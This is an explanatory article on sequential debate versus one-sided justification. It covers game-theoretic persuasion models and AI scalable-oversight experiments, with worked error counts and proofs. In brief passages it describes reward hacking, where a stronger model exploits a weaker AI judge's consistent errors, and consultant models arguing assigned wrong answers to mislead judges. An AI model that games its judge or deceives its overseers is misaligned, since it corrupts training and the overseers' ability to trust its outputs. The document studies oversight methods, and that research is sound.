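# Sequential debate compared with one-sided justification as ways to reach correct verdicts

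## What are the two protocols, and what counts as a wrong verdict?

Sequential debate and one-sided justification are two ways for a judge to learn the answer to a question from people or AI systems that know it. In one-sided justification, a single speaker argues for a conclusion and nobody replies. In sequential debate, two speakers with opposed aims take turns, and the second hears the first before replying. In both procedures, each speaker wants to persuade the judge whether or not they are right, and the judge lacks the time or skill to go through all the evidence alone. Economists have studied such procedures since at least the 1980s as part of the theory of persuasion. AI safety researchers have studied them since 2018 as ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

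*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes two friends who disagree about which of two television channels, A or B, is better, and a third person who will judge. A respected expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, each naming the better channel for that day. Both friends have read all five, but the judge has read none and has time to hear about only two. Suppose the better channel is the one the expert preferred on at least three days, which is the majority rule in the paper's formal model, and the expert preferred A only on Monday and Tuesday. If A's supporter speaks alone, he can present those two reports, and a judge who then picks A is wrong even though everything presented was true. If A's supporter presents Tuesday's report and B's supporter replies with Wednesday's, the judge knows of one day for each channel and still has to decide what to make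 of the other three.

Glazer and Rubinstein call the five days aspects, the facts that together settle which verdict is correct. A state is one complete list of how the aspects turned out. The judge also needs a persuasion rule, which determines which verdict follows from which arguments. Two examples are "choose A if its supporter can show any two reports in its favour" and "choose A only if the two reports are for consecutive days".

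### The protocols

In Glazer and Rubinstein's version of one-sided justification, one speaker presents two arguments and the judge decides. AI researchers call their version consultancy, a name from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge can question the consultant between speeches. These questions let the judge probe the case to some extent, but nobody who knows the evidence has a reason to attack it.

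Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use a courtroom as their example of persuasion by one party. A judge must convict or acquit, and gains only from the just verdict. The prosecutor gains from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and there is no defence lawyer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives an everyday example, in which a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is taking part in a consultancy.

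In a sequential debate, one side argues first and the other may respond before the listener decides. Glazer and Rubinstein define it this way in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, and their formal model has one argument and one reply. Other versions run for many turns. Closing speeches in a trial are sequential debates, as is a comment on a journal article followed by the author's reply.

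In simultaneous debate, each speaker commits to an argument before hearing the opponent's argument for that round, as when two parties must file written submissions by the same deadline. If there are several rounds, each speaker can rebut what the opponent said in earlier ones. The format is meant to give both speakers the same opportunities, whereas in a sequential debate the last speaker can attack the opponent's final argument without facing a reply.

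In the AI literature, "debate" can involve simultaneous or sequential speeches. Michael and colleagues had their debaters write opening statements simultaneously and then speak in turn. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used simultaneous speeches in every round. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used simultaneous speeches in its main experiments and ran a separate comparison with sequential ones.

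Researchers usually compare these protocols with a baseline called direct answering, in which the judge decides without hearing any speaker. Consultancy can be worse than this baseline if the consultant misleads the judge more often than he informs him, so a debate that beats consultancy may still be no better than leaving the judge alone. Where the speakers hold a document that the judge cannot see, experimenters often add a judge who reads the whole document as an upper reference point.

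### Why AI researchers took up debate

The economic work is about how to design the procedure. Glazer and Rubinstein ask which persuasion rule gives the fewest wrong verdicts when speakers know the rule and try to win. In their model, a speaker can withhold a fact but cannot misstate one.

Researchers on AI oversight came to the subject from a problem in training. Developers train many AI systems on human ratings, which makes highly rated outputs more likely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how this stops working as tasks become harder for people to judge. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as with a robot learning a backflip. For harder tasks still, the person cannot tell whether an answer is right even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. One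 could train a second system to point out flaws, but it may also be mistaken, and someone then has to point that out. Debate is the natural extension of this process, in which two systems keep objecting to each other until the dispute reaches a point that the person can judge.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first system answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. After each statement, a judge might have considered the question settled while lacking a fact that one of the systems had. The exchange follows a single line of argument and leaves out most of what one could say about either place.

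In the full procedure, both systems see the question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one system's gain is the other's loss. The debates serve as training, and once the systems have learned to win them, a user can take the answer and skip the argument. The paper openly assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and it leaves whether this holds in any given setting to experiment. It also argues from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve or check, that an opponent greatly extends what a limited judge can supervise. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes the hope of training systems for tasks beyond human ability while keeping them in line with human preferences.

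Researchers call this general problem scalable oversight. It now takes a more specific form because AI models do much of the rating that people used to do. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider a developer who uses last year's model to judge the outputs of a new, stronger one during training. The new model can raise its score by doing the task better or by reward hacking, which here means exploiting errors the judge makes consistently. A judge that scores the model's solution without reading an opponent's reply is relying on one-sided justification, so whether a reply reduces wrong verdicts directly affects how such training turns out.

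### Assigned and open speakers

In an assigned protocol, the experimenter chooses which side a speaker defends. Michael and colleagues gave their consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback. If raters cannot tell true from false, such training produces a model that only sounds truthful, and a consultant told to defend a wrong answer is an extreme version of that model. The even split also gives consultancy and debate the same starting odds, because in a debate over two answers one speaker always has the right one.

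The even split puts consultancy at a disadvantage, though. Real advisers are usually right more than half the time, but a judge who always trusts the consultant in this design scores 50%. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the speaker choose which answer to defend, and argued that anyone testing debate should compare it with this version. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added a matching open debate, where one debater takes the answer it prefers and the other must defend the alternative. For both open formats, they reused the assigned conversations in which the speaker's side matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly.

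*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) goes further in this direction. A proposer writes and defends its own solution to a problem, and a critic then decides whether to agree. This is closer to the original proposal of Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in which the two systems may argue for the same answer, so neither has to lie. Some debates therefore contain no disagreement. The table shows how much the arrangements differ.

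| Study | Order of speeches in debate | Who chooses the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001 | Sequential and simultaneous versions | Nobody: each speaker always wants the same verdict |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Simultaneous openings, then in turn | Experimenter |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Simultaneous | Experimenter |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Simultaneous, with a sequential comparison | Experimenter; one speaker in the open versions |
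| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Critic reads the answer, then both speak simultaneously | Proposer picks an answer; critic agrees or disagrees |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | In turn: solution, critique, sometimes a rebuttal | Proposer picks an answer; critic earns its reward when the judge rejects it |

### Equal length

Glazer and Rubinstein allow two arguments in total under every protocol. Either one speaker makes both, or each of two speakers makes one. If each debater could make as many arguments as a consultant, a judge might do better after a debate simply because he had seen more of the evidence, and we couldn't tell whether the reply had helped. With enough time, the choice of protocol wouldn't matter at all. In the television case, a judge who can hear all five reports never errs, regardless of who presents them.

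The experimenters follow the same principle with text. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters per turn and the consultant 1,500, and also doubled the consultant's allowance for quotations. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words over three rounds, with 150 words for each debater's speech and 300 for each of the consultant's. They also kept the limits strict because AI judges tend to favour longer arguments regardless of content.

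The two protocols can still differ when they have the same length limit. The speaker with the correct answer has half as much room in a debate as he would have alone. A limit per round also doesn't fix the total length if the judge decides when to stop. Michael and colleagues let their judges do this, with a small score penalty for each extra round. A debate between AI models also uses a second model to produce its arguments, so part of any gain could come from the extra computation. Elasky and colleagues tried to control for this by running some consultancies with two independent consultants.

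### Measures of error

A mistake, in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, is a state in which the protocol leads to the wrong verdict. Five aspects with two possible values each give 2⁵ = 32 states, and one can go through them all. For each state *s*, let *m*(*s*) be the probability of a wrong verdict when both speakers play as well as they can. This is 0 or 1 in most cases, but under simultaneous debate the best play can involve choosing at random, and then a state may count as half a mistake. The total is

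*m* = Σ *m*(*s*), summed over all 32 states,

and every state has equal weight. A judge who always chose channel A without listening would make 16 mistakes, one for each state in which B is better. If all states are equally likely, dividing the total by 32 gives the probability of a wrong verdict.

Experimenters measure accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on a sample of questions with known answers, because nobody can list the states of the world behind a question about a short story or a piece of code. For an assigned consultancy, Khan and colleagues run each question twice, once with the consultant arguing each side, and average the two results.

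Accuracy counts two kinds of error together: accepting a wrong claim (false acceptance) and rejecting a correct one (false rejection). In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, these are convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and the judge considers them equally bad. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Glazer and Rubinstein likewise look for rules under which a listener accepts justified requests and rejects unjustified ones. In AI training, the two errors have different effects. Elasky and colleagues argue that a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward from good work. The distinction requires a single claim to judge, such as a proposer's answer. When a judge picks between two answers on an equal footing, every wrong verdict both accepts a wrong answer and rejects a correct one.

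Accuracy can also make a useless judge look good. Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. One judge accepts every answer and is 80% accurate. Another checks each answer, accepts 60 of the 80 correct ones and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones, and is only 76% accurate.

| | Judge who always agrees | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Correct answers rejected (false rejections) | 0 | 20 |
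| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| F1 for correct answers | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The judge who always agrees has higher accuracy than the checking judge, although his verdicts carry no information about which answers are wrong. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which corrects for this. It averages two F1 scores, one for the correct answers and one for the wrong answers. Each score is twice the number of answers the judge rightly placed in that class, divided by that doubled number plus all false acceptances and false rejections. The checking judge's F1 score for the wrong answers is 32 / (32 + 24) = 0.57. Because macro-F1 is a plain average, the 20 wrong answers count for as much as the 80 correct ones, and a judge who never rejects anything gets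 zero for half of the measure.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also uses all four counts. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The checking judge scores 0.46. The formula gives zero divided by zero for the judge who always agrees, and the score is usually recorded as 0 in that case.

The problem with accuracy arises mostly in open protocols. When consultants are assigned correct and incorrect answers equally often, a judge who always agrees scores 50%, the same as guessing. Macro-F1 also shifts with the proportion of correct answers. If half of the 100 answers were correct and the checking judge kept the same error rates, his macro-F1 would rise from 0.70 to about 0.77. Scores from two protocols are therefore comparable only when the judge faces a similar mix of right and wrong answers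 in both.

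## How accurate can a judge be after hearing one side?

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a judge who hears only one speaker reaches the wrong verdict in at least 4 of the 32 states. If all states are equally likely, he is right at most 87.5% of the time, and he needs an unusual persuasion rule to reach that rate.

### The five-aspect model

In the television example, suppose only A's supporter speaks. Choosing A is correct if A is better on at least three of the five days. The days are independent, so the judge can't infer anything about one day from another.

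The speaker can only show that particular aspects favour A. He cannot make a general claim such as "A is better on most days" or admit that an aspect favours B. He is limited to two arguments, which is one too few to prove his case. With three, he could prove it exactly when it was true, so the judge would make no mistakes.

With one speaker, a persuasion rule amounts to a list of pairs of days that the judge fixes in advance. The judge chooses A if the speaker can show that A is better on both days of a listed pair, and otherwise chooses B. He makes a false acceptance when A is better on only two days and those two form a listed pair. He makes a false rejection when A is better on three or more days but no two of them form a listed pair.

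| Winning pairs | False acceptances | False rejections | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two days | 10 | 0 | 10 | 68.8% |
| Two consecutive days | 4 | 1 | 5 | 84.4% |
| Two of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday | 4 | 0 | 4 | 87.5% |

If the judge rules for A whenever A's supporter shows him any two favourable days, he is wrong in all ten states in which A is better on exactly two days. He would also make ten mistakes if he ignored the supporter and followed Monday's report alone. The supporter can show two favourable days in 26 of the 32 states, so showing them is weak evidence that A is better.

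If the two days must be consecutive, the speaker wins wrongly in only four states. But the judge now wrongly rejects A when it is better on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, which brings the total number of errors to five.

The best rule divides the week into two groups, Monday to Wednesday and Thursday to Friday, and requires both days to come from the same group. If A is better on three days, at least two of them fall in one group, so the judge never rejects a correct claim. The judge wrongly accepts a claim only when A is better on exactly two days and both are in the same group. This is true of four of the ten possible pairs: Monday and Tuesday, Monday and Wednesday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and Thursday and Friday.

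In all four mistakes, the judge wrongly sides with the speaker. A judge who would rather wrongly choose B than wrongly choose A can apply the same rule to B's supporter instead, and then every mistake will be a wrong choice of B.

A judge can usefully group sources of evidence even when no source is better than another. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) illustrate this in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* with five people called Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward. The judge accepts two supporters of the same gender and rejects a mixed pair. This rule helps because a speaker with three supporters always has two of the same gender, while a speaker with only two often does not.

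### Why no rule makes fewer than four mistakes

In the proof, the five days are points, and a line joins two points if that pair wins. Each line causes one mistake, in the state where A is better on exactly those two days. There are also ten states in which A is better on exactly three days, and the judge errs in each unless a line joins two of those three days. One line prevents the mistake in three of these states, since the third day can be any of the remaining three.

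- With four or more lines, the lines alone cost at least four mistakes.
- With three lines, two must share a point, because three separate lines would need six points. Those two lines take care of one state in common, so the three lines together take care of at most eight of the ten. The judge makes at least 3 + 2 = 5 mistakes.
- With two lines, he makes at least 2 + 4 = 6 mistakes. With one line, he makes at least 1 + 7 = 8, and with none at least 10.

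The minimum is therefore four, and reaching it requires exactly four lines that cover all ten states. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that only one pattern does this, a triangle plus a separate line, apart from renaming the days or changing which side speaks.

Accepting some pairs only part of the time doesn't help either. Suppose the judge accepts certain pairs with probability one half, and this is the best the speaker can get in a particular set of states. The judge gains by raising the probability if A is the correct answer in most of those states, and by lowering it to zero if A is wrong in most of them. Glazer and Rubinstein used this argument in 2006 to show that there is always a best rule that doesn't randomize the verdict.

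They also showed that the judge need not commit to the best rule in advance. The speaker can choose among his winning arguments so that the judge still wants to follow the rule after hearing them. For example, suppose A's supporter shows Thursday and Friday only when he cannot show two of the first three days. The judge then sees Thursday and Friday in four states. A is better in three of them, so he would choose A even without committing to the rule.

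### More than five aspects

Chevaleyre and Maudet, in *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, extend the one-speaker model to *n* aspects, of which the speaker may show *k*. Suppose *n* is odd, *k* is less than half of *n*, and the judge accepts any *k* arguments. He never rejects a correct claim, and his number of mistakes is

C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*n*, (*n* − 1)/2),

where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways of choosing *t* aspects out of *n*. Each term counts the states in which exactly *t* aspects support the speaker, which is enough to satisfy the judge but short of a majority. With five aspects and two arguments, the only term is C(5, 2) = 10. With 21 aspects, a majority is 11. A judge who accepts any ten arguments is wrong in 16.8% of states, and one who accepts any nine is wrong in 30.8%. If he accepts any three, he is wrong in almost exactly half.

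At the other extreme, the judge can accept a claim only if it comes with one particular set of arguments. Chevaleyre and Maudet proved that his error rate rises with the size of the set, because he rejects more correct claims when he demands more arguments. His error rate is lowest when he asks about a single named aspect, but even then he is wrong roughly 40% of the time if there are about 20 aspects in total.

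For rules between these extremes, they ran simulations with 21 aspects. When the speaker had to show three arguments from the same group, the error rate was 47% with three groups, 36% with five, 26% with six and 21% with seven groups of three. They also tried long lists of randomly chosen sets and reported an error rate of 8% for 100,000 sets of nine arguments each. These figures are rough. An exact count gives 27.5% for the seven groups of three, and the expected rate for the random sets of nine is about 21%. The exact counts still support the general pattern that smaller groups give fewer mistakes.

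The grouping rule does well with five aspects partly because the judge hears two of the three facts that make a majority. If he could hear only two facts out of 21, he could divide the aspects into nine groups of two and one of three. He would still never reject a correct claim, but he would be wrong in 46% of states, a higher error rate than if he asked about one named aspect.

### Questions from the judge

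So far, the speaker has chosen what to show the judge. In many consultancies the judge can ask questions, as in the experiments by Michael and colleagues, and this might make up for the missing opponent. In 2004, Glazer and Rubinstein studied a simple version in which the speaker can claim anything, true or false, and the judge then checks at most one fact before deciding. One of their examples is an employer who has time to call only one of an applicant's previous employers.

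Suppose an applicant has had three jobs, and the employer wants to hire him if he did well in at least two. The eight combinations of good and bad performance are equally likely. If the employer doesn't randomize, one of his best rules is to hire anyone who can produce a good report from the first or second job. He then hires wrongly in two of the eight cases, when the applicant did well only in the first job or only in the second.

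The employer can do better by asking the applicant to name two jobs in which he did well, then tossing a coin to decide which of the two former employers to call. An applicant who did well in two jobs always passes. One who did well in only one has to name another in which he did badly, and the employer catches him half the time. There are three such states, each counting as half a mistake, for a total of 1.5 mistakes. This raises the employer's accuracy from 75% to 81.25%.

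No rule can bring the sum of the mistake probabilities across all types of applicant below 1.5. Consider an applicant who did well in jobs 1 and 2 only. Whatever he says, the employer either turns him down, which is a mistake, or relies on a check of at most one job. If the check is on job 1, an applicant who did well only in that job could have said the same thing and passed. The same is true of job 2. The probabilities of a mistake for these three applicants must therefore add up to at least one. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. It gives one inequality for each pair of jobs, and adding the three inequalities counts each applicant who did well in only one job twice. The total is smallest when each of those applicants passes half the time and everyone else is judged correctly.

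Choosing at random which fact to check is particularly useful when one fact means little without the other. In another example, a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. If each witness could have given any of ten accounts with equal probability, there are 100 possible pairs of accounts. The best rule without chance leads to nine mistakes, while checking a witness at random leads to five.

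For other questions, the judge gains nothing by flipping a coin. Suppose a speaker has two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the judge wants to accept him if they add up to at least 1. A judge who ignores the speaker and checks one score, whether fixed in advance or picked at random, is wrong a quarter of the time. If the speaker chooses which score to show, and the judge accepts only scores of at least 2/3, the error rate falls to one sixth. The threshold is higher than 1/2 because the speaker will show his better score. No random check can lower the error rate further.

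With two facts, the judge can always keep his error rate to one third or less. If a share δ of requests is justified, rejecting every request gives an error rate of δ. If he uses a coin toss instead, he accepts every justified request and at most half of the others, so his error rate is at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of δ and (1 − δ)/2 is never more than one third.

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) tested these models in a laboratory with 540 people. Each speaker saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told the judge what they were, truthfully or not. A hand was good if its cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions and at least 9 in others. The judge earned money for accepting good hands and rejecting bad ones, while the speaker earned money whenever the judge accepted.

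| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy, good hand = 11 or more | Judge's accuracy, good hand = 9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Only the speaker's message | 52% | 64% |
| One card, chosen by the judge | 78% | 87% |
| One card, chosen by the speaker | 77% | 83% |
| Highest accuracy in equilibrium with one card | 81% | 89% |

Seeing one card helped the judges a great deal, but who chose the card made no significant difference to their accuracy. The theory predicts this, since the question is again whether the sum of two numbers is high enough. In the sessions with a threshold of 11, when speakers chose, they almost always showed their higher card, and the judges accepted if it was high enough. When the judges chose, they checked the card with the higher claimed value only about 65% of the time. They often saw a less informative card, but they caught a false statement in 30% of the cases where the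 speaker claimed a good hand.

### Why the questions must be unpredictable

Sher's *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (2014) explains when questions help for a much wider class of problems. In his model, the speaker claims that a certain state holds, the judge asks for a piece of evidence, and the speaker either produces it or fails. He proved that longer conversations do no better than the best rule of this kind if the speaker can present only the same amount of evidence.

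He also proved that the exchange is better than a single presentation of evidence only if the judge gains by choosing his questions at random. If the speaker can predict the question, he knows what he will have to show, and the judge would do just as well to announce the requirement in advance. With random questions, the speaker may have to prove any part of his claim, including a false one.

Sher gives an example with three facts, each either 0 or 1, in which the speaker deserves to win if the number of 1s is even. The speaker can show the judge only one fact. Without questions, the judge can do no better than to accept anyone who shows a 0, which is wrong in three of the eight states. With questions, the speaker states all three facts and the judge checks one at random. In each of the four undeserving states, the speaker needs to lie about only one fact, so he escapes detection two times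 out of three. Questions therefore reduce the error rate only slightly, from 3/8 to (4 × 2/3)/8 = 1/3.

Questions don't make the judge more accurate under a condition that Sher calls foresight. It holds when every speaker with a justified claim has a piece of evidence that is at least as hard to fake as anything else he could show. For example, if a candidate for a programming job can solve a task that no unqualified candidate could solve, he can predict that the employer will ask for the solution and bring it along.

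The best rule is also easier to find with random questions. Sher showed how to compute the best questioning rule efficiently, in time that grows moderately with the number of states. Finding the best rule for a single presentation is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020) strengthened this result in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, showing that unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a rule with noticeably more than half the accuracy of the best one. A judge can reach half by always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is right more often. These results are about the worst cases, and a problem with a simple structure, such as the five-aspect model, can be much easier.

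The five-aspect model doesn't satisfy foresight, so random questions can reduce the judge's mistakes in it. Suppose A's supporter has to name three days on which A is better, and the judge then asks for the reports on two of them, chosen at random. If A is better on three or more days, the supporter always passes. If A is better on exactly two, he has to add a false day, and he passes only if the judge asks for the two true ones, which happens with probability 1/3. A is better on exactly two days in ten states, so the mistakes add up to 10/3, or about 3.33.

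This is also the lowest possible number with one speaker who can show two aspects. By the L-principle, for each of the ten states in which A is better on exactly three days, the probability of a mistake in that state plus the probabilities in the three states where A is better on only two of those days must be at least one. Adding the ten inequalities counts each two-day state three times, so the sum of the mistake probabilities across all states cannot fall below 10/3. The judge's accuracy rises from 87.5% to 89.6%, while the best sequential debate makes three mistakes and reaches 90.6%.

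## How does a single reply reduce the errors?

Suppose A's supporter presents only one report, and B's supporter presents another after hearing it. The judge still learns two of the five reports. With the best persuasion rule, he reaches the wrong verdict in three of the 32 states, compared with four when A's supporter presents both reports.

### The best rule

A persuasion rule for this debate lists the replies that win for B after each possible opening. If B's supporter gives any other reply, or has no report in his favour, the judge chooses A. If A's supporter has nothing to open with, the judge chooses B. Glazer and Rubinstein showed that the following rule makes as few mistakes as possible. The numbers refer to the aspects in their model.

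| A's supporter opens with | Replies that win for B | A's supporter wins with this opening if A is better on |
|---|---|---|
| Monday (1) | Tuesday (2) | Monday and Tuesday |
| Tuesday (2) | Wednesday (3) or Friday (5) | Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday |
| Wednesday (3) | Thursday (4) | Wednesday and Thursday |
| Thursday (4) | Tuesday (2) or Friday (5) | Tuesday, Thursday and Friday |
| Friday (5) | Monday (1) or Thursday (4) | Monday, Thursday and Friday |

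The last column follows from the other two, because B's supporter can present only days on which B is better. If A's supporter opens with Tuesday, B's supporter must reply with Wednesday or Friday, and he can't if A is better on both days.

In a state where A is better only on Monday and Wednesday, A's supporter could present those two days under the best one-speaker rule and win wrongly. In the debate, B's supporter can answer Monday with Tuesday and Wednesday with Thursday, so the judge correctly chooses B.

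If A is better on Monday, Thursday and Friday, his supporter should open with Friday. Only Monday or Thursday can answer it, and A is better on both, so the judge correctly chooses A. If he opened with Monday or Thursday instead, he would lose, because B's supporter could answer either with Tuesday.

When A is better on four or five days, his supporter always has a safe opening. The judge makes his three mistakes in these states, where 1 stands for a day on which A is better and 2 for a day on which B is better:

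| State | What happens | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2, 2, 2) | A's supporter opens with Monday, and B's supporter doesn't have Tuesday | False acceptance of A |
| (2, 2, 1, 1, 2) | A's supporter opens with Wednesday, and B's supporter doesn't have Thursday | False acceptance of A |
| (1, 2, 1, 2, 1) | B's supporter can answer Monday with Tuesday, and Wednesday or Friday with Thursday | False rejection of A |

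A's supporter has all the days in at least one row of the last column in the other nine states with three days for A, but in none of the other eight states with two.

### Why two winning replies are better than one

Adding a reply doesn't improve accuracy by itself. In their expository note, Glazer and Rubinstein consider a rule under which B's supporter must answer with the next day of the week, and A's supporter always loses if he opens with Friday. A's supporter then wins exactly when A is better on two consecutive days. The one-speaker rule that asks for two consecutive days has the same condition, so both rules lead to the same five mistakes. For example, if A is better on Monday and Tuesday, A's supporter shows both days under the one-speaker rule, while in the debate he shows Monday and B's supporter can't answer with Tuesday.

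The debate does better when some openings have two winning replies. If either Wednesday or Friday beats Tuesday as a reply, A's supporter can win with Tuesday only if A is better on all three days. If he wins, he has established a majority with a single report. A speaker on his own can't establish a majority with two reports.

The disadvantage is that A's supporter has at most five winning combinations of days, one for each of the five openings, whereas a judge who hears one speaker can accept as many as ten different pairs of days. Combinations of three days never cause a false acceptance, but five of them aren't enough to cover all ten states in which A is better on exactly three days. The best rule therefore mixes combinations of two and three days.

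### Why no rule makes fewer than three mistakes

Every opening must have at least one winning reply. If A's supporter could always win by showing Monday, for example, the judge would be wrong in five states: the one in which A is better only on Monday, and the four in which A is better on Monday and one other day. Five mistakes are already too many for a good rule, so each of its winning combinations has at least two days.

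As in the one-speaker proof, each two-day combination causes one false acceptance and lets A's supporter win in three of the ten states with exactly three days for A. A three-day combination lets him win in only one of them, and a larger combination in none. The proof then depends on how many different two-day combinations the rule contains:

- With none, A's supporter wins in at most five of the ten three-day states, so the judge makes at least five mistakes.
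- With one, A's supporter wins in at most 3 + 4 = 7 of the ten states. The judge makes at least three false rejections and one false acceptance.
- With two, A's supporter wins in at most 6 + 3 = 9 of the ten states. The judge makes at least one false rejection and two false acceptances.
- With three or more, the judge makes at least three false acceptances.

The proof also shows that under any best rule, at least two of the three mistakes favour the speaker who opens. All three favour him if, for example, Monday is beaten by the reply Tuesday, Tuesday by Wednesday, Wednesday by Monday or Thursday, Thursday by Friday, and Friday by Monday or Wednesday. The judge then never wrongly rejects A, but he wrongly accepts it when A is better only on Monday and Tuesday, only on Tuesday and Wednesday, or only on Thursday and Friday. As with one speaker, the judge can therefore choose which kind of mistake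 to risk by choosing who opens.

The listener can't reduce the number of mistakes by deciding some exchanges with a coin toss. His expected number would be an average over rules that don't involve chance, and each of those leads to at least three mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein also considered letting the opening argument determine who speaks second, so that A's supporter sometimes speaks twice, but the minimum is still three.

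In this model, the improvement over one-sided justification is small, especially if the judge can ask the single speaker random questions.

### What the judge learns from a missing reply

The judge in a debate can do better than guess only because each speaker chose what to present. Taken literally, the two reports don't help him, because they establish one day for A and one for B, and the other three days are equally likely to give either channel the majority.

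If A's supporter opens with Monday and B's supporter replies with Wednesday, the judge can infer that A is better on Tuesday, because otherwise B's supporter would have replied with Tuesday and won. The judge therefore knows about three days after hearing about only two. A needs just one of the remaining two days for a majority, so A is the right choice in three of the four possible states.

The judge can also learn from the opening. Suppose A's supporter opens with Monday and B's supporter replies with Tuesday. If A were better on both Wednesday and Thursday, A's supporter could have won by opening with Wednesday, and if A were better on both Thursday and Friday, they could have won by opening with Friday. B must therefore be better on at least one day of each pair. Five states remain, and A is the right choice only in the one where A is better on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

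These inferences depend on how the speakers choose when several arguments would do equally well. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that A's supporter opens with the earliest day that B's supporter can't beat, or with his earliest favourable day if he has no such opening. B's supporter gives the earliest winning reply he has, or otherwise presents the earliest day in his favour. Working through all the states gives the following counts:

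| Opening for A | Reply for B | States in which this exchange occurs | States among these in which A is correct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | 5 | 1 | B |
| Monday | Wednesday | 4 | 3 | A |
| Monday | Thursday or Friday | 3 | 3 | A |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday | 4 | 0 | B |
| Tuesday | Monday | 2 | 2 | A |
| Wednesday | Thursday | 2 | 0 | B |
| Wednesday | Monday | 3 | 2 | A |
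| Wednesday | Tuesday | 2 | 2 | A |
| Thursday | Tuesday | 2 | 0 | B |
| Thursday | Monday | 1 | 1 | A |
| Friday | Monday | 1 | 0 | B |
| Friday | Tuesday | 1 | 1 | A |

In the two remaining states, all five days favour the same channel and one supporter has nothing to present. The judge can be certain of the right verdict in 20 of the 32 states, although he never sees more than two reports. His three mistakes come from the three exchanges that leave him uncertain.

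In ordinary conversation, people draw similar conclusions from what others leave out. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this by assuming that speakers cooperate. If someone who can see a whole room says that most of the people in it are economists, we conclude that some are not, because a helpful speaker would otherwise have said "all". Glazer and Rubinstein point out that this explanation fails for debates, where the speaker may be trying to mislead the listener. The judge can still learn from an omission, because he assumes that B's supporter wants to win and would have given a better reply if one were available.

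### An opening as a claim about three days

Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, explains the best rule in terms of claims and refutations. Suppose first that A's supporter could simply name three days on which A is better, and B's supporter could win by refuting one of these claims. The judge would never make a mistake. If A has a majority, its supporter can name three days on which A is better, and B's supporter can't refute any of the claims. If A has no majority, at least one of the three claims must be false, which B's supporter can refute.

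A single speaker can make the same claim, but the judge then has to find the false day himself, and random questions sometimes miss it. An opponent who has read all five reports knows which day is false and needs to present only that report.

In the five-aspect model, A's supporter can't state such a claim, but the judge can treat his opening as one. For example, the judge can take an opening with Tuesday to mean "A is better on Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday", which B's supporter can refute by showing that B is better on Wednesday or Friday. There are ten possible sets of three days but only five openings. If the judge matched each opening to one set, he would wrongly reject A in the five cases where A is better on exactly the three days of an unmatched set.

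Lipman describes a way to cover more of them. An opening with Monday can stand for "A is better on Monday, Tuesday and at least one other day". This covers three sets at once, but B's supporter can refute it only with Tuesday, the only other day in all three. He can't refute it if A is better on just Monday and Tuesday, even though the claim is then false. In the best rule above, Monday and Wednesday each cover three sets and the other openings cover one each, so together they cover nine of the ten sets. The uncovered set causes the false rejection, and the Monday and Wednesday claims cause the two false acceptances.

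This account also explains why a debate can be free of mistakes if speakers may admit facts against themselves, as Glazer and Rubinstein show. A's supporter can then open by showing a day for A or conceding a day to B, so he has ten openings for the ten sets. The days are treated as a circle, with Monday after Friday. If A's supporter shows a day, B's supporter must answer with one of the next two days. If A's supporter concedes a day, B's supporter must answer with the day before it or one of the two days after it.

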